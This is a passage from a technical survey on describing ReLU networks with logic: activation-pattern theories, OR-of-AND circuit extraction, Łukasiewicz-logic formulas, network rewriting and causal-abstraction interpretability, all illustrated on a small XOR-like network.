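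The patterns alone, without coordinates or weights, are enough to show that "h3 is on" is not a half-space condition. Suppose the inputs that turn on h3 formed a convex set, and take one input with pattern 101 and another with pattern 011. Then h3 would be on along the whole line segment between them, so h1 or h2 would be on at every point of it. But the segment starts where h1 is on and ends where h2 is on, and these are open sets that don't overlap, so some point on the segment belongs to neither. The set is therefore not convex, so it can't be a half-space. Curto and colleagues use an argument of this kind to show that some sets of three-neuron patterns cannot come from convex receptive fields. *Hyperplane Neural Codes and the Polar Complex* (2018) studies the harder question of which sets of patterns a single layer of half-spaces can produce.

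The patterns do not include the mapping between patterns and inputs, which *A no-go theorem for one-layer feedforward networks* (2013) calls the "dictionary". Without its named variables, the algebra records only the number of patterns.

### Repairing the corollary

The theory of network A differs from the wording of the corollary in several places, most importantly in how it treats units beyond the first layer. Villani and McBurney assign each unit one variable, which stands for the condition that the input lies in a half-space. For h3, the condition changes with the states of h1 and h2, and one variable cannot stand for several conditions at once.

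There are two ways to repair this. One is to keep a single variable per unit and let it mean "this unit is on", as in the theory above. The corollary then holds with its list of variables unchanged, but the remark about the alphabet fails for deeper units, because their variables no longer stand for half-space conditions. The other is to give each half-space condition its own variable. Network A then needs four, for x − y > 0, y − x > 0, x − y > 0.5 and y − x > 0.5. With axioms such as "if x − y > 0.5, then x − y > 0", these four variables also leave five valuations and an algebra of 32 elements. The remark about the alphabet then holds, but a deep unit may need a separate variable for every pattern of the units before it. The algebra can also become finer than the network requires, because a hyperplane that matters in one context may extend into others where it plays no role.

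The corollary also lists only terms that join variables with "and". In network A, conjunctions of p₁, p₂ and p₃ produce seven of the 32 elements, including "always true" and "always false". They cannot express pattern 100, which requires h3 to be off. Adding "not" fixes this, and since every Boolean algebra is closed under "not", Villani and McBurney presumably meant to include it.

Earlier, the paper refers to propositions in a first-order logic, although the corollary and the text just before it are about propositional logic. First-order logic can describe objects and their properties and quantify over those objects, as in "for every input x, if x − y > 0.5, then the output is positive". A propositional theory cannot refer to x or y. Replacing "first-order" with "propositional" makes the text consistent.

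A richer theory could include the arithmetic. In *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025), the starting point is an exact description of a ReLU unit with preactivation s and output z:

$$(s \le 0 \,\wedge\, z = 0) \;\vee\; (s \ge 0 \,\wedge\, z = s).$$

A true-or-false pattern variable for each unit selects which side of the "or" applies, and linear equations connect the layers. If "on" requires s to be strictly positive, the axiom ¬(p₁ ∧ p₂) no longer needs to be added by hand, because x − y and y − x cannot both be positive and the axiom therefore follows from the weights. With the inequalities above, a unit whose preactivation is exactly zero can count as on or off, so p₁ and p₂ could both be true when x = y.

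### Training as a map between theories

Villani and McBurney also claim that applying backpropagation, which calculates how training should adjust each weight, gives a morphism of trees and theories. A morphism is a map that preserves structure, in this case "and", "or" and "not". They do not construct the morphism, but they see it as a reason to study networks using category theory, an approach they later extended to transformers.

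There are morphisms between any two of these finite algebras, so the existence of one means little. A more useful morphism would keep the variables fixed, so that "h1 is on" before a training step corresponds to "h1 is on" after it. Such a map from the old algebra to the new one exists exactly when the old axioms still hold, that is, when the step creates no new patterns. Changing y − x to 1.1y − x in h2 breaks this condition, because p₁ ∧ p₂ is no longer always false. The new network has six patterns and an algebra of 64 elements. Since all five old patterns survive, a map from the new algebra to the old one can still keep the variables fixed.

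Finkel and colleagues partly repair the claim for networks without biases. If the network has one hidden layer and no unit's weights are all zero, every existing pattern survives any small enough change to the weights, so there is always a map from the new algebra to the old. At any depth, for almost all choices of weights, a small enough change leaves the set of patterns unchanged, so the two theories are identical. These results cover only patterns with full-dimensional regions, so for network A they would leave out the pattern 000 on the diagonal. They also cover only small changes. Over a whole training run, patterns can both appear and disappear, and then there may be no map in either direction that keeps the variables fixed.

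### Exact Shapley values

The division into regions also gives Villani and McBurney a way to calculate SHAP values, which are commonly used to explain individual predictions. SHAP compares the output for an input x with the output for a baseline x̄, such as an average case, and divides the difference among the input's components. To do this, it switches the components one at a time from their baseline values to their actual values. A component's share, called its Shapley value, is the change in output when that component is switched, averaged over all possible orders of switching.

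If x, x̄ and all the mixed inputs lie in the same activation region, the network is affine on all of them, and the share of component i is simply

$$w_i\,(x_i - \bar{x}_i),$$

where wᵢ is its weight in the region's formula. The condition matters a great deal. Take the input (0.9, 0.2) in network A, where the output is 0.2 and the region's formula is x − y − 0.5. With the baseline (0.8, 0.1), all four combinations of values lie in the same region, and the shares are 0.1 for x and −0.1 for y. With the baseline (0.5, 0.5), the other three combinations all give an output of 0, and the correct shares are 0.1 each. The simple formula would give 0.4 and 0.3, which add up to 0.7, even though the output differs by only 0.2.

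Villani and McBurney acknowledge that replacing a component with its baseline value usually moves the input to another region. They therefore also prove a general version that uses the correct affine formula for each mixed input. This version is exact everywhere, but it sums over every subset of the other components, so the number of terms doubles with each additional component.

### Decisions as ORs of ANDs

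The corollary describes the states a network's units can be in, but not how the output depends on them. In *Expressiveness of Rectifier Networks*, Pan and Srikumar (2016) had already proved a result relating the two for classifiers with one hidden layer, which they call two-layer networks because they count the output layer. The classifier outputs "yes" when a weighted sum of its hidden units plus a constant w₀ is at least 0.

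Multiplying a ReLU unit by a positive number is the same as multiplying its preactivation by that number. The size of each output weight can therefore move into the hidden unit, leaving only its sign. This divides the hidden units into a positive group P, whose outputs count in favour of "yes", and a negative group N, whose outputs count against it. Let aₖ be the preactivation of unit k. The theorem is that the classifier answers "yes" exactly when there is a subset S₁ of P such that, for every subset S₂ of N,

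$$w_0 + \sum_{k \in S_1} a_k - \sum_{k \in S_2} a_k \;\ge\; 0.$$

Each inequality tests which side of a hyperplane the input lies on. "There is a subset" becomes a large OR and "for every subset" becomes a large AND, so the decision is an OR of ANDs of hyperplane tests.

To prove this, suppose the classifier outputs "yes", and let S₁ contain the positive units that are on. The sum over S₁ is then the positive units' total contribution. No choice of S₂ can subtract more than the negative units actually do, because leaving out a unit that is on, or including one that is off, never makes the subtracted sum larger. All the tests for this S₁ therefore succeed. Conversely, suppose all the tests succeed for some S₁. The test where S₂ contains exactly the negative units that are on shows that the sum over S₁ is at least as large as the amount the negative units subtract. The positive units contribute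 at least the sum over S₁, so the classifier's total is at least 0.

The same decision can also be written as an AND of ORs, with "for every S₂" before "there is an S₁". Swapping these phrases usually changes a statement's meaning, but it doesn't here because, for any given input, the hardest S₂ to pass is the set of negative units that are on, whatever S₁ is.

In network A, the output is positive exactly when h1 + h2 − 0.5 is positive. Both h1 and h2 belong to the positive group, so there are no negative units to check, and the decision is an OR over four subsets:

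| Subset S₁ | Test |
|---|---|
| neither unit | −0.5 > 0, which always fails |
| h1 | x − y > 0.5 |
| h2 | y − x > 0.5 |
| h1 and h2 | (x − y) + (y − x) − 0.5 > 0, which always fails |

The decision is therefore

$$(x - y > 0.5) \;\vee\; (y - x > 0.5).$$

Pan and Srikumar count a total of exactly 0 as "yes", so they would write "at least 0.5", but the proof also works with strict inequalities. The formula has the same two tests as the smallest decision structure for network A.

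With n₁ positive and n₂ negative units, the general formula has 2ⁿ¹⁺ⁿ² tests. Pan and Srikumar show that this exponential growth is sometimes unavoidable. When all n hidden units have the same sign, 2ⁿ − 1 tests are always enough, but if there are at least n inputs and n is greater than 1, some networks need all of them. Network A has two hidden units feeding its decision, but two tests are enough instead of three because h1 and h2 are opposites and cancel when added.

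They also tested whether the larger form is as easy to learn. They generated data from random ReLU networks with 3 or 10 hidden units and trained other networks on it. ReLU networks of the original size learned it with low error. Networks of the same size whose units make nearly all-or-nothing decisions failed, as the theorem would suggest. With 2ⁿ units, these networks were large enough to represent the answer, but training still did not always find it. A logical form can therefore be exactly equivalent to a network but much harder to learn.

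In *Learning Constraints for Structured Prediction Using Rectifier Networks* (2020), Pan, Mehta and Srikumar later applied a translation of this kind to language tasks where several decisions have to fit together. They trained a network with one hidden layer to recognise valid combinations and converted it into a system of linear constraints. Adding these constraints improved predictions, especially when there were few training examples.

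### Logical circuits for deeper networks

Pan and Srikumar left deeper networks as an open question. *Deep Networks as Logical Circuits* (Snyder and Vishwanath, 2019) extended the result to fully connected ReLU networks of any depth. Its logical circuits are formulas built from AND and OR gates, with linear tests as inputs.

The construction relies on the fact that ReLU(a) is the larger of 0 and a. A sum of ReLU units with positive weights is therefore the largest total we can get by choosing which preactivations to include. Subtracting such a sum means subtracting a maximum, which is the same as adding a minimum. Snyder and Vishwanath split each layer's weights into positive and negative parts and use two lists of on-or-off choices, μ for the units that enter with a positive sign and τ for those that enter with a negative sign. Whenever a value passes through a negative weight, μ and τ exchange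 roles for all the earlier layers. For a network with d hidden layers, this gives

$$f(x) = \max_{\mu^d}\,\min_{\tau^d}\cdots\max_{\mu^1}\,\min_{\tau^1} P(\mu, \tau, x),$$

where P is an affine function of x for each fixed choice of μ and τ. Setting both lists to the network's real activation pattern at x gives exactly f(x).

A maximum is at least 0 exactly when at least one of its members is, and a minimum is at least 0 exactly when all of them are. Replacing each "max" with OR and each "min" with AND therefore turns the statement f(x) ≥ 0 into a formula. For networks with one hidden layer, this is Pan and Srikumar's result.

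The full formula is enormous, but Snyder and Vishwanath prove that it still gives the right decision if μ and τ range only over boundary states, which are activation patterns that occur with both "yes" and "no" decisions. For network A, it's enough to consider the states of h1 and h2 and treat h3 > 0 as the decision. When both units are off, the answer is always "no", but when exactly one is on, it can be either. The boundary states are therefore 10 and 01, and the formula reduces to the two tests above. In general, the shorter formula preserves the decision but may not reproduce the numerical output.

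Snyder and Vishwanath used this to study why networks large enough to memorise their training examples often still do well on new data. They trained networks with three, six and nine hidden layers on three artificial datasets with two inputs. When a straight line could separate the classes, networks of every size almost always learned a linear classifier. Additional layers created more activation regions, but the new boundaries mostly ran parallel to the decision boundary. On a somewhat harder dataset, the nine-layer network had 622 activation patterns, but only six were boundary states, and its decision reduced to an OR of six linear tests.

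They turned this into a measure of capacity based on the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. A known theorem bounds the VC dimension of a Boolean formula using the number of adjustable parameters, the number of distinct inequalities and their degree. For the nine-layer network on this dataset, the formula-based bound was 335, while a bound based on the architecture alone was about 710,000. On the hardest dataset, with 144 boundary states, the formula-based bound was about 22,000.

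The small numbers do not guarantee good performance on new data, because a VC bound applies to a class of classifiers chosen before training, and this formula depends on the boundary states of the trained network. Snyder and Vishwanath acknowledge this and call their use of the measure for a single trained network informal. The numbers do show that the learned decision has a short description, which may help explain why the network generalises.

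Their other experiments used networks trained to separate MNIST digits 0–4 from 5–9. Although the training labels only distinguished these two groups, the intermediate classifiers in the logical circuits often picked out individual digits. One network classified all 1,000 of its training images correctly but only 78% of the test images, and it misclassified 45% of the 4s in the test set as belonging to 5–9. In its circuit, Snyder and Vishwanath found a component that excluded 4s in the training data but often failed to do so in the test data. Replacing this component with a separate network trained to tell 4s from 5–9 reduced the error on 4s to 9% and raised overall accuracy to 83%.

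This shows that the circuit can help someone find and fix a mistake. It is less clear whether the original network goes through the same intermediate steps. Snyder and Vishwanath note that the circuit does not resemble the network's architecture, and their repair replaced part of the formula but left the network's weights unchanged. The repair produced a better classifier, but it did not show that the original network contained a distinct component for excluding 4s. Some of the circuits were also hard to interpret. One handled 7s by adding a classifier that accepted both 7s and 0s, then using another to remove the 0s.

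The MNIST circuits differed from one run to the next, and Snyder and Vishwanath chose which of their 21 runs to show mainly by whether the circuit fitted on a page. To find the boundary states, they evaluated the network on a grid of inputs. A grid over 784 pixels would have been impossible to search, so they placed a linear layer of four to six units in front of the network and searched over those units' values. A grid can miss a narrow region, and if it misses a boundary state, the circuit may not match the network exactly. They knew of no efficient way to calculate the boundary states directly from the weights.

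## The network as a formula in many-valued logic

The propositional theory of network A records which units can be on together, but it leaves out the output. If we replace h3 with ReLU(2h1 + 2h2 − 1), the output doubles everywhere, yet each unit is on for the same inputs as before, so the theory stays the same. A decision structure records the output, but only by storing an affine function at each leaf, outside the logic.

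In *Extracting Formulae in Many-Valued Logic from Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang and Bölcskei (2024) view ReLU networks as the circuit counterpart of Łukasiewicz logic, whose truth values are all the numbers from 0 to 1. The network's inputs become the truth values of variables, and its output becomes the truth value of a formula. This requires inputs and outputs between 0 and 1, which network A has.

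### Connectives as clipped linear functions

Łukasiewicz logic has counterparts of the usual connectives, defined by arithmetic on truth values:

| Formula | Reading | Truth value |
|---|---|---|
| ¬x | not x | 1 − x |
| x ⊕ y | x or y | min(1, x + y) |
| x ⊙ y | x and y | max(0, x + y − 1) |
| x → y | if x, then y | min(1, 1 − x + y) |
| x ↔ y | x exactly when y | 1 minus the distance between x and y |

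Negation and ⊕ are enough to define the other connectives. For example, x ⊙ y is ¬(¬x ⊕ ¬y), and x → y is ¬x ⊕ y. The maximum of x and y is (x ⊙ ¬y) ⊕ y. The part in brackets is the amount by which x exceeds y, or 0 if it doesn't, so adding y gives the maximum.

If all the variables are 0 or 1, the connectives behave as in propositional logic, where "x and x" and "x or x" both mean the same as x. Between 0 and 1, repeating a variable can change the value. For example, 0.7 ⊙ 0.7 is 0.4 and 0.7 ⊕ 0.7 is 1.

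The link to neural networks comes from the function σ(t) = min(1, max(0, t)), a ReLU that also stops at 1. The first four connectives are all σ applied to a linear expression with whole-number coefficients:

$$\neg x = \sigma(1-x), \quad x \oplus y = \sigma(x+y), \quad x \odot y = \sigma(x+y-1), \quad x \to y = \sigma(1-x+y).$$

Ordinary ReLU units can compute the logical connectives, because x ⊙ y equals ReLU(x + y − 1) and x ⊕ y equals 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y) for truth values x and y. The connective ↔ combines several of these operations. We can therefore turn any formula into a ReLU network by connecting the units for its connectives in the right order. For (x ⊕ x) ⊙ ¬y, one of Zhang and Bölcskei's examples, the first layer computes ReLU(1 − 2x) and passes y along, and the next unit outputs ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − 2x) − y).

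### McNaughton's theorem

McNaughton proved in 1951 exactly which functions the formulas of Łukasiewicz logic can express. A function f that takes n numbers from 0 to 1 and returns a number from 0 to 1 is the truth function of some formula if and only if

- f is continuous, and
- there are finitely many linear functions m₁x₁ + … + mₙxₙ + b, with whole numbers for all the coefficients and constants, such that f agrees with one of them at every point.

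One direction is easy to see. A variable on its own has coefficient 1, and the connectives only add, subtract and clip at 0 or 1, so fractional coefficients never appear. The other direction is much harder because it requires a way to find a formula for every such function.

Network A doesn't meet the second condition, because one of its pieces is x − y − 0.5. A formula has the value 0 or 1 when its variables are all 0 or 1, so no formula can match network A's output of 0.5 at the corner (1, 0).

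Doubling the output of network A removes the fraction. The formula d = ¬(x ↔ y) has the truth value |x − y|, so d ⊙ d has the value max(0, 2|x − y| − 1), which is exactly twice the network's output. Plain Łukasiewicz logic can therefore express the doubled network but not the original.

Expressing the original takes a slightly richer logic. As Preto and Finger (2026), in *A Polynomial-Size Logical Twin for Neural Networks*, explain, Gerla extended the language with operators δₙ, which divide a truth value by n. The result is rational Łukasiewicz logic, whose formulas express all the functions in McNaughton's theorem with fractions allowed as coefficients. Network A's output is

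$$\delta_2(d \odot d).$$

On the input (0.9, 0.2), d is 0.7, d ⊙ d is 0.4, and half of that is 0.2, as before. On (0.6, 0.4), d is 0.2, so d ⊙ d is clipped to 0.

We can also read an input's region from the formula if we write d as (x ⊙ ¬y) ⊕ (y ⊙ ¬x). The two parts have the values of h1 and h2, so x ⊙ ¬y is positive exactly when h1 is on, and y ⊙ ¬x exactly when h2 is on. Similarly, d ⊙ d is positive exactly when h3 is on. Evaluating the formula therefore gives the activation pattern as well as the output. This version of d is also the textbook formula for XOR, "x and not y, or y and not x", applied to degrees of truth.

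To handle real coefficients, Di Nola and Leuştean added operators that multiply a truth value by any fixed number from 0 to 1. Zhang and Bölcskei credit Amato, Di Nola and Gerla with connecting these logics to neural networks with rational weights, and Di Nola and others with doing so for real weights. Both groups used clipped units, with σ in place of ReLU. Zhang and Bölcskei extended the connection to ordinary ReLU networks and supplied an algorithm that extracts a formula from a given network.

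### Extracting a formula

The algorithm first replaces every ReLU unit with clipped ones. The inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the weights are fixed, so each unit's preactivation t has a known upper limit. If the limit is at most 1, ReLU and σ give the same result. If it is a larger whole number B, several clipped units together do the work of one:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(t) = \sigma(t) + \sigma(t-1) + \cdots + \sigma(t-B+1).$$

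For t = 1.7 and B = 2, the first term is 1 and the second is 0.7.

The next step finds a formula for each clipped unit by removing variables one at a time. Suppose f is a linear function with whole-number coefficients in which x has a positive coefficient, and let g be f − x. Then

$$\sigma(f) = (\sigma(g) \oplus x) \odot \sigma(g+1).$$

We can check this by cases:

- If g is at least 1, both sides are 1. If g is at most −1, both sides are 0.
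- If g is between −1 and 0, σ(g) is 0 and σ(g + 1) is g + 1. The right side is then x ⊙ (g + 1), which is max(0, g + x).
- If g is between 0 and 1, σ(g + 1) is 1 and the right side is g ⊕ x, which is min(1, g + x).

In the last two cases, g + x is f, and the result is σ(f) because f can't exceed 1 in the first of them or fall below 0 in the second. If a variable has a negative coefficient, the identity σ(f) = ¬σ(1 − f) is first used to reverse the signs.

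Zhang and Bölcskei demonstrate this on the unit σ(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1). Removing x₁ gives

$$(\sigma(-x_2+x_3-1) \oplus x_1) \odot \sigma(-x_2+x_3).$$

The expression −x₂ + x₃ − 1 is never positive, so the first σ is 0 and the bracket reduces to x₁. The remaining σ(x₃ − x₂) is x₃ ⊙ ¬x₂. The unit's formula is therefore x₁ ⊙ (x₃ ⊙ ¬x₂), or "x₁ and x₃ and not x₂". In this case the positive weights correspond to plain inputs in the formula and the negative weight to a negated one.

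Finally, the algorithm combines the formulas layer by layer, replacing each reference to an earlier unit's output with that unit's formula.

For the doubled version of network A, the first-layer units are σ(x − y) and σ(y − x), with the formulas x ⊙ ¬y and y ⊙ ¬x. Call their values u and v. The last unit is σ(2u + 2v − 1), since its value never exceeds 1. Removing u and v one step at a time gives

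$$\bigl(\bigl(\bigl((v \odot v) \oplus u\bigr) \odot (v \oplus v)\bigr) \oplus u\bigr) \odot (u \oplus v \oplus v).$$

Zhang and Bölcskei measure a formula's length by counting variable occurrences. This formula has length 9, and substituting the formulas for u and v brings it to 18. The equivalent formula d ⊙ d has length 8 when written out in full. The algorithm does not find this shorter formula because it removes single variables and so never forms the sum u ⊕ v. If the network had an extra unit that computed h1 + h2 before the final step, the same algorithm would return d ⊙ d.

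Fractional weights require one more identity. If s is a common denominator of a unit's weights and bias, then

$$s\,\sigma(t) = \sigma(st) + \sigma(st-1) + \cdots + \sigma(st-(s-1)),$$

and every term on the right has whole-number coefficients. The algorithm finds a formula for each term, divides each one by s and joins the results with ⊕. For the unit σ(½x₁ + ½x₂ − ½), s is 2 and the terms are σ(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and σ(x₁ + x₂ − 2). The second is always 0, so the formula is δ₂(x₁ ⊙ x₂).

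This can be expensive for trained weights. A weight rounded to two decimal places can have a denominator of 100, which turns one unit into 100 units with weights 100 times as large. The version for real weights avoids the multiplication by removing a fraction of a variable at a time. For example, Zhang and Bölcskei translate the unit σ(x₁/√2 − 2x₂) into

$$\bigl(\Delta_{1/\sqrt{2}}\,x_1\bigr) \odot \neg(x_2 \oplus x_2),$$

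where Δ multiplies a truth value by the number in its subscript. They provide a Python implementation for all three kinds of weights.

### Deep networks and shorter formulas

Because the algorithm follows the network's layers, networks that compute the same function can give formulas of very different lengths. Zhang and Bölcskei show this with a hat-shaped function g, which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.5 and then falls back to 0. A small ReLU network computes it as ReLU(2x) − 2ReLU(2x − 1), and the algorithm returns

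$$(x \oplus x) \odot \neg(x \odot x).$$

In propositional logic, this formula would mean "x and not x", which is a contradiction. Its value is 0 when x is 0 or 1, but 1 (completely true) when x is 0.5.

Applying g s times in a row gives a sawtooth with 2ˢ straight pieces. A deep network can compute it by repeating the layers for g. Each repetition replaces the four occurrences of x in g's formula with copies of the previous formula, so the final length is exactly 4ˢ. A network with one hidden layer needs 2ˢ units, each with a weight of 2ˢ, and the length of its formula grows roughly like 2 to the power 2ˢ⁺¹. For s = 3, the deep network's formula has length 64, while 2 to the power 2ˢ⁺¹ is 65,536.

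Zhang and Bölcskei also tested the algorithm on randomly generated formulas in one variable, with lengths from 4 to 14 and 500 trials for each length. They turned each formula into a deep network and extracted a formula from the network. The extracted formulas were almost as short as the originals, and formulas in three variables gave similar results. Two older methods, which work from the function's graph and handle only one variable, produced longer formulas. The algorithm also produced longer formulas when it started from networks with one hidden layer.

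They infer that the algorithm can preserve algebraic structure in the data a network was trained on if that structure shows up in the network's architecture. The experiments support only part of this. Each deep network came directly from a formula, with a few units for every connective, so it already had the formula's structure. The experiments don't test whether gradient-based training produces networks with a comparable structure.

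### Rewriting one network into another

Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Neural Networks by Many-Valued Logic*, use the translation to study all the networks that compute the same function. Some ways of changing a network without changing its function are well known. For instance, we can multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. Others replace units within a layer by different units with the same total effect. These changes don't connect all equivalent networks, as one of their examples shows:

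$$\mathrm{ReLU}(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1).$$

Both sides equal σ(x), but the left side has two hidden layers and the right side has one. To get from one to the other, we have to change both layers at once.

Łukasiewicz logic already has rules for such changes. Its axioms are a finite list of equations between formulas. Many are familiar, such as x ⊕ ¬x = 1, ¬¬x = x, and the rules that order and grouping make no difference to ⊕ and ⊙. One that looks less familiar is (x ⊙ ¬y) ⊕ y = (y ⊙ ¬x) ⊕ x, where both sides are the larger of x and y. Each axiom corresponds to an equation between small networks. Regrouping x ⊙ (y ⊙ z) as (x ⊙ y) ⊙ z, for example, gives

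$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x+\mathrm{ReLU}(y+z-1)-1) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x+y-1)+z-1),$$

which involves two layers.

Chang proved in the late 1950s that these axioms are complete, meaning that if two formulas have the same truth value for all values of their variables, the axioms can turn one into the other in finitely many steps. Zhang and Bölcskei apply this result to networks. To turn one network into another that computes the same function, they extract a formula from the first, rewrite it with the axioms and build the second from the result. In one of their examples, the extracted formula is (¬x ⊙ ¬x) ⊙ (x ⊙ y). Regrouping puts ¬x next to x. Their conjunction is 0, so the whole formula reduces to 0 and the network outputs 0 for every input.

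The basic theorem applies to two networks under these conditions:

- All weights and biases are whole numbers.
- Both networks take n inputs from 0 to 1, produce one output from 0 to 1, and agree on all such inputs.
- Every hidden unit is on for some of these inputs and off for others.
- The weights into the output are not all zero.
- No two units in the same layer have the same incoming weights and the same bias.

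The conditions on units exclude trivial variations, such as adding a unit that is never on or splitting a unit into identical copies. The doubled network A meets them all, and so does the version with an extra unit for h1 + h2. The axioms must therefore connect the formula of length 18 to d ⊙ d. The theorem guarantees that a finite chain of steps exists but doesn't bound its length.

One obstacle in the proof is that a formula written as a single line can fail to preserve the network's architecture. Zhang and Bölcskei describe two networks that both compute max(0, 6x − 5). One first computes x ⊙ x ⊙ x ⊙ x and x ⊙ x in parallel and then joins them with ⊙. The other computes x ⊙ x and then joins three copies of the result. After substitution, both give the same formula, six copies of x joined by ⊙.

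Their solution is a normal form that postpones the substitution. It is a graph with the same layers as the clipped network. Each node holds a formula, and the edges show where to substitute it. The graph is normal if each node's formula is one the extraction algorithm produces for a single clipped unit with whole-number weights. Rewriting can replace a formula at a node, merge two layers by carrying out a substitution, or split a layer by undoing one. Any network that meets the conditions can be recovered exactly from its normal graph.

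Equivalent networks with different architectures have different normal graphs, so this normal form, unlike many in other areas of logic, does not give every function one standard formula. This raises the question of whether any one formula is the network's own. Zhang and Bölcskei leave the computational complexity of the normal form to future work.

They extend the theorem to rational and real weights by adding axioms for the operators that divide or multiply truth values. They also consider networks that need to agree only on a finite grid of inputs, which makes more networks equivalent and requires more axioms. On the corners of the square, for example, the doubled network A agrees with the simpler network that outputs |x − y|, since both compute XOR there. The basic axioms cannot turn d ⊙ d into d, because the two differ inside the square. If only the corners count, x ⊙ x = x becomes an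 axiom and turns d ⊙ d into d in one step.

Zhang and Bölcskei point out that this method resembles Shannon's work on switching circuits in the 1930s. Shannon translated a circuit into a Boolean formula, simplified the formula and built a smaller circuit from it.

### Constants and multiplication

All of these results assume that inputs and outputs lie between 0 and 1. Heiman, Kuusisto and Turunen (2026), in *Neural networks as fuzzy logic formulas*, allow arbitrary real numbers by scaling them. "Fuzzy logic" is a general name for logics with degrees of truth. For a sufficiently large k, they map the range from −k to k onto the range from 0 to 1:

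$$\mathrm{scale}_k(x) = \frac{k+x}{2k}.$$

The number 0 then becomes the truth value ½, so plain Łukasiewicz logic cannot express even a simple sum. Suppose a formula expressed x + y under this scaling. Replacing the variable for y with the negation of the variable for x would give a formula for x + (−x), which is always 0. The truth value of that formula would always be ½, but McNaughton's theorem rules out formulas whose truth value is a constant fraction.

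Rational Pavelka logic solves this problem by adding a constant for every fraction from 0 to 1. It also gives a short formula for network A, which needs no scaling. The output is d ⊙ ½, because |x − y| + ½ − 1 equals |x − y| − ½.

Heiman and colleagues then add the ordinary product of truth values, x · y. It differs from ⊙, since 0.7 · 0.7 is 0.49 while 0.7 ⊙ 0.7 is 0.4. With this product, the logic can express, up to scaling, every function built from variables and rational constants using addition, multiplication and ReLU, such as ReLU(x + xy) + y. The term xy is curved, so this function is beyond ordinary ReLU networks, which multiply variable quantities only by constants.

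If the logic allows variables on at most one side of every product, its formulas match ReLU networks with rational weights. If it allows products of up to d variable quantities, its formulas match expressions of degree d. Multiplication is therefore useful for describing ordinary networks because it can express fractional weights, but products of two variables add functions that these networks don't compute.

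Heiman and colleagues also state that Rational Pavelka logic can express every network with rational weights without any product. This is false for fractional weights under their definition, which scales inputs and outputs by the same k. For example, the scaled output of the unit ReLU(x/2) rises half as fast as its scaled input when x is positive. Formulas of Rational Pavelka logic cannot express this, because the variables' coefficients remain whole numbers even when constants are added.

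The problem is in the proof step that removes fractions. This step multiplies the whole network by a common denominator D and builds a formula for inputs scaled by kD, but then applies the formula to inputs scaled by k. The formula is correct if inputs range up to kD and outputs up to k, so the claim holds if inputs and outputs may have different scales.

Heiman and colleagues also consider a logic that includes division, but they allow division only between expressions without variables, because unrestricted division would produce formulas that no ReLU network can represent. For example, the formula that divides 0 by x has the value 0 for every positive x but counts as 1 when x is 0, and a ReLU network can't reproduce this jump.

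### Reading the formulas

Zhang and Bölcskei hope that extracted formulas will give a logical description of a network's training data. But a formula describes the network's function on every input, including inputs far from any training example. For example, exact formulas for the two XOR networks that Schlüter and colleagues trained would differ near the centre of the square, and this difference would reflect the networks rather than XOR.

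Short formulas can still be informative. The formula x₁ ⊙ (x₃ ⊙ ¬x₂) is easier to understand than the weights it came from, and d ⊙ d shows that network A computes a difference between x and y, then responds only if that difference is large. Reading such formulas correctly takes some practice, because the connectives look like those of propositional logic but represent arithmetic operations.

The formula's length is a more serious obstacle, because it can double each time the algorithm removes a variable from a unit and needs formulas for two simpler units. Zhang and Bölcskei prove that a unit's formula has length at most 2ᵐ − 1, where m is the sum of the sizes of its weights. For a unit with 20 inputs and weights of 1 or −1, this limit is about a million, before any substitution between layers. Preto and Finger object that replacing ReLU units with clipped ones generally also adds units,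 which may itself cause exponential growth. They offer an alternative whose size grows only polynomially.

Heiman and colleagues say that explanation requires logics that people find easy to process, and that it is debatable whether fuzzy logic is one of them. Preto and Finger think symbolic descriptions are often easier to interpret than networks, but they acknowledge that people may not be able to make sense of large formulas. They see a more immediate use in formal verification, where a computer processes the formula. Researchers have already used such formulas to check some networks for robustness and reachability, meaning which outputs a network can produce.

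## The view that reasoning lies in learned features and circuits

Decision structures, propositional theories and Łukasiewicz formulas all follow algebraically from a network's weights and can describe its behaviour exactly. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead look for circuits, the parts of a trained network that carry out identifiable steps of a computation. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that a network's weights and activation functions already provide an exact account of it. People lack a simpler account that they can understand and that is still faithful to how the network works.

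The best argument for this standard is that different procedures can compute the same function. In one account of network A, the network adds h1 and h2, subtracts 0.5 and outputs the result if it is positive. In another, it does the same with the larger of h1 and h2. At most one of the two units is on for any input, so both accounts predict the right output everywhere, but only the first describes what h3 does. Researchers tell such accounts apart in a large network by changing activations and comparing the results with what each account predicts.

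### Ablation and interchange interventions

The simplest intervention is ablation, which replaces a component's output with a constant, usually zero or the component's average over a dataset. Setting h2 to zero in network A changes the output for (0.1, 0.9) from 0.3 to 0 but leaves the output for (0.9, 0.2) at 0.2, so by this test h2 matters only for the first input. Setting h2 to its average over the whole square, 1/6, raises the output for (0.9, 0.2) to about 0.37, even though h2 was already zero for that input. The apparent importance of a component can therefore depend on the replacement value.

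In an interchange intervention, also known as activation patching, we record some of the network's activations on a source input and use them to replace the corresponding activations while the network processes a base input. Suppose the base input is (0.9, 0.2), which gives h1 = 0.7 and h2 = 0, and the source input is (0.1, 0.9), which gives h2 = 0.8. If we replace only h2, h3 receives 0.7 and 0.8, and the network outputs 1. The account with the sum predicts this output, while the account with the larger value predicts 0.3.

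During this run h1 and h2 are both on, which the axiom ¬(p₁ ∧ p₂) excludes. The propositional theory of network A covers only the states that some input produces, so it does not apply to this run. A causal account must also cover states that no input produces.

### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction makes this requirement precise. The proposed explanation is a small causal model with its own variables and rules. An alignment assigns a group of the network's units to each variable and translates their activations into that variable's values. The causal model is an exact abstraction of the network if every intervention that the alignment can translate has the same result in both.

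Geiger and colleagues also use a graded version, interchange intervention accuracy, which is the proportion of interchange interventions for which the two outputs agree. The abstraction is exact when the accuracy is 100%. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), researchers who study large language models in practice aim for approximate abstraction.

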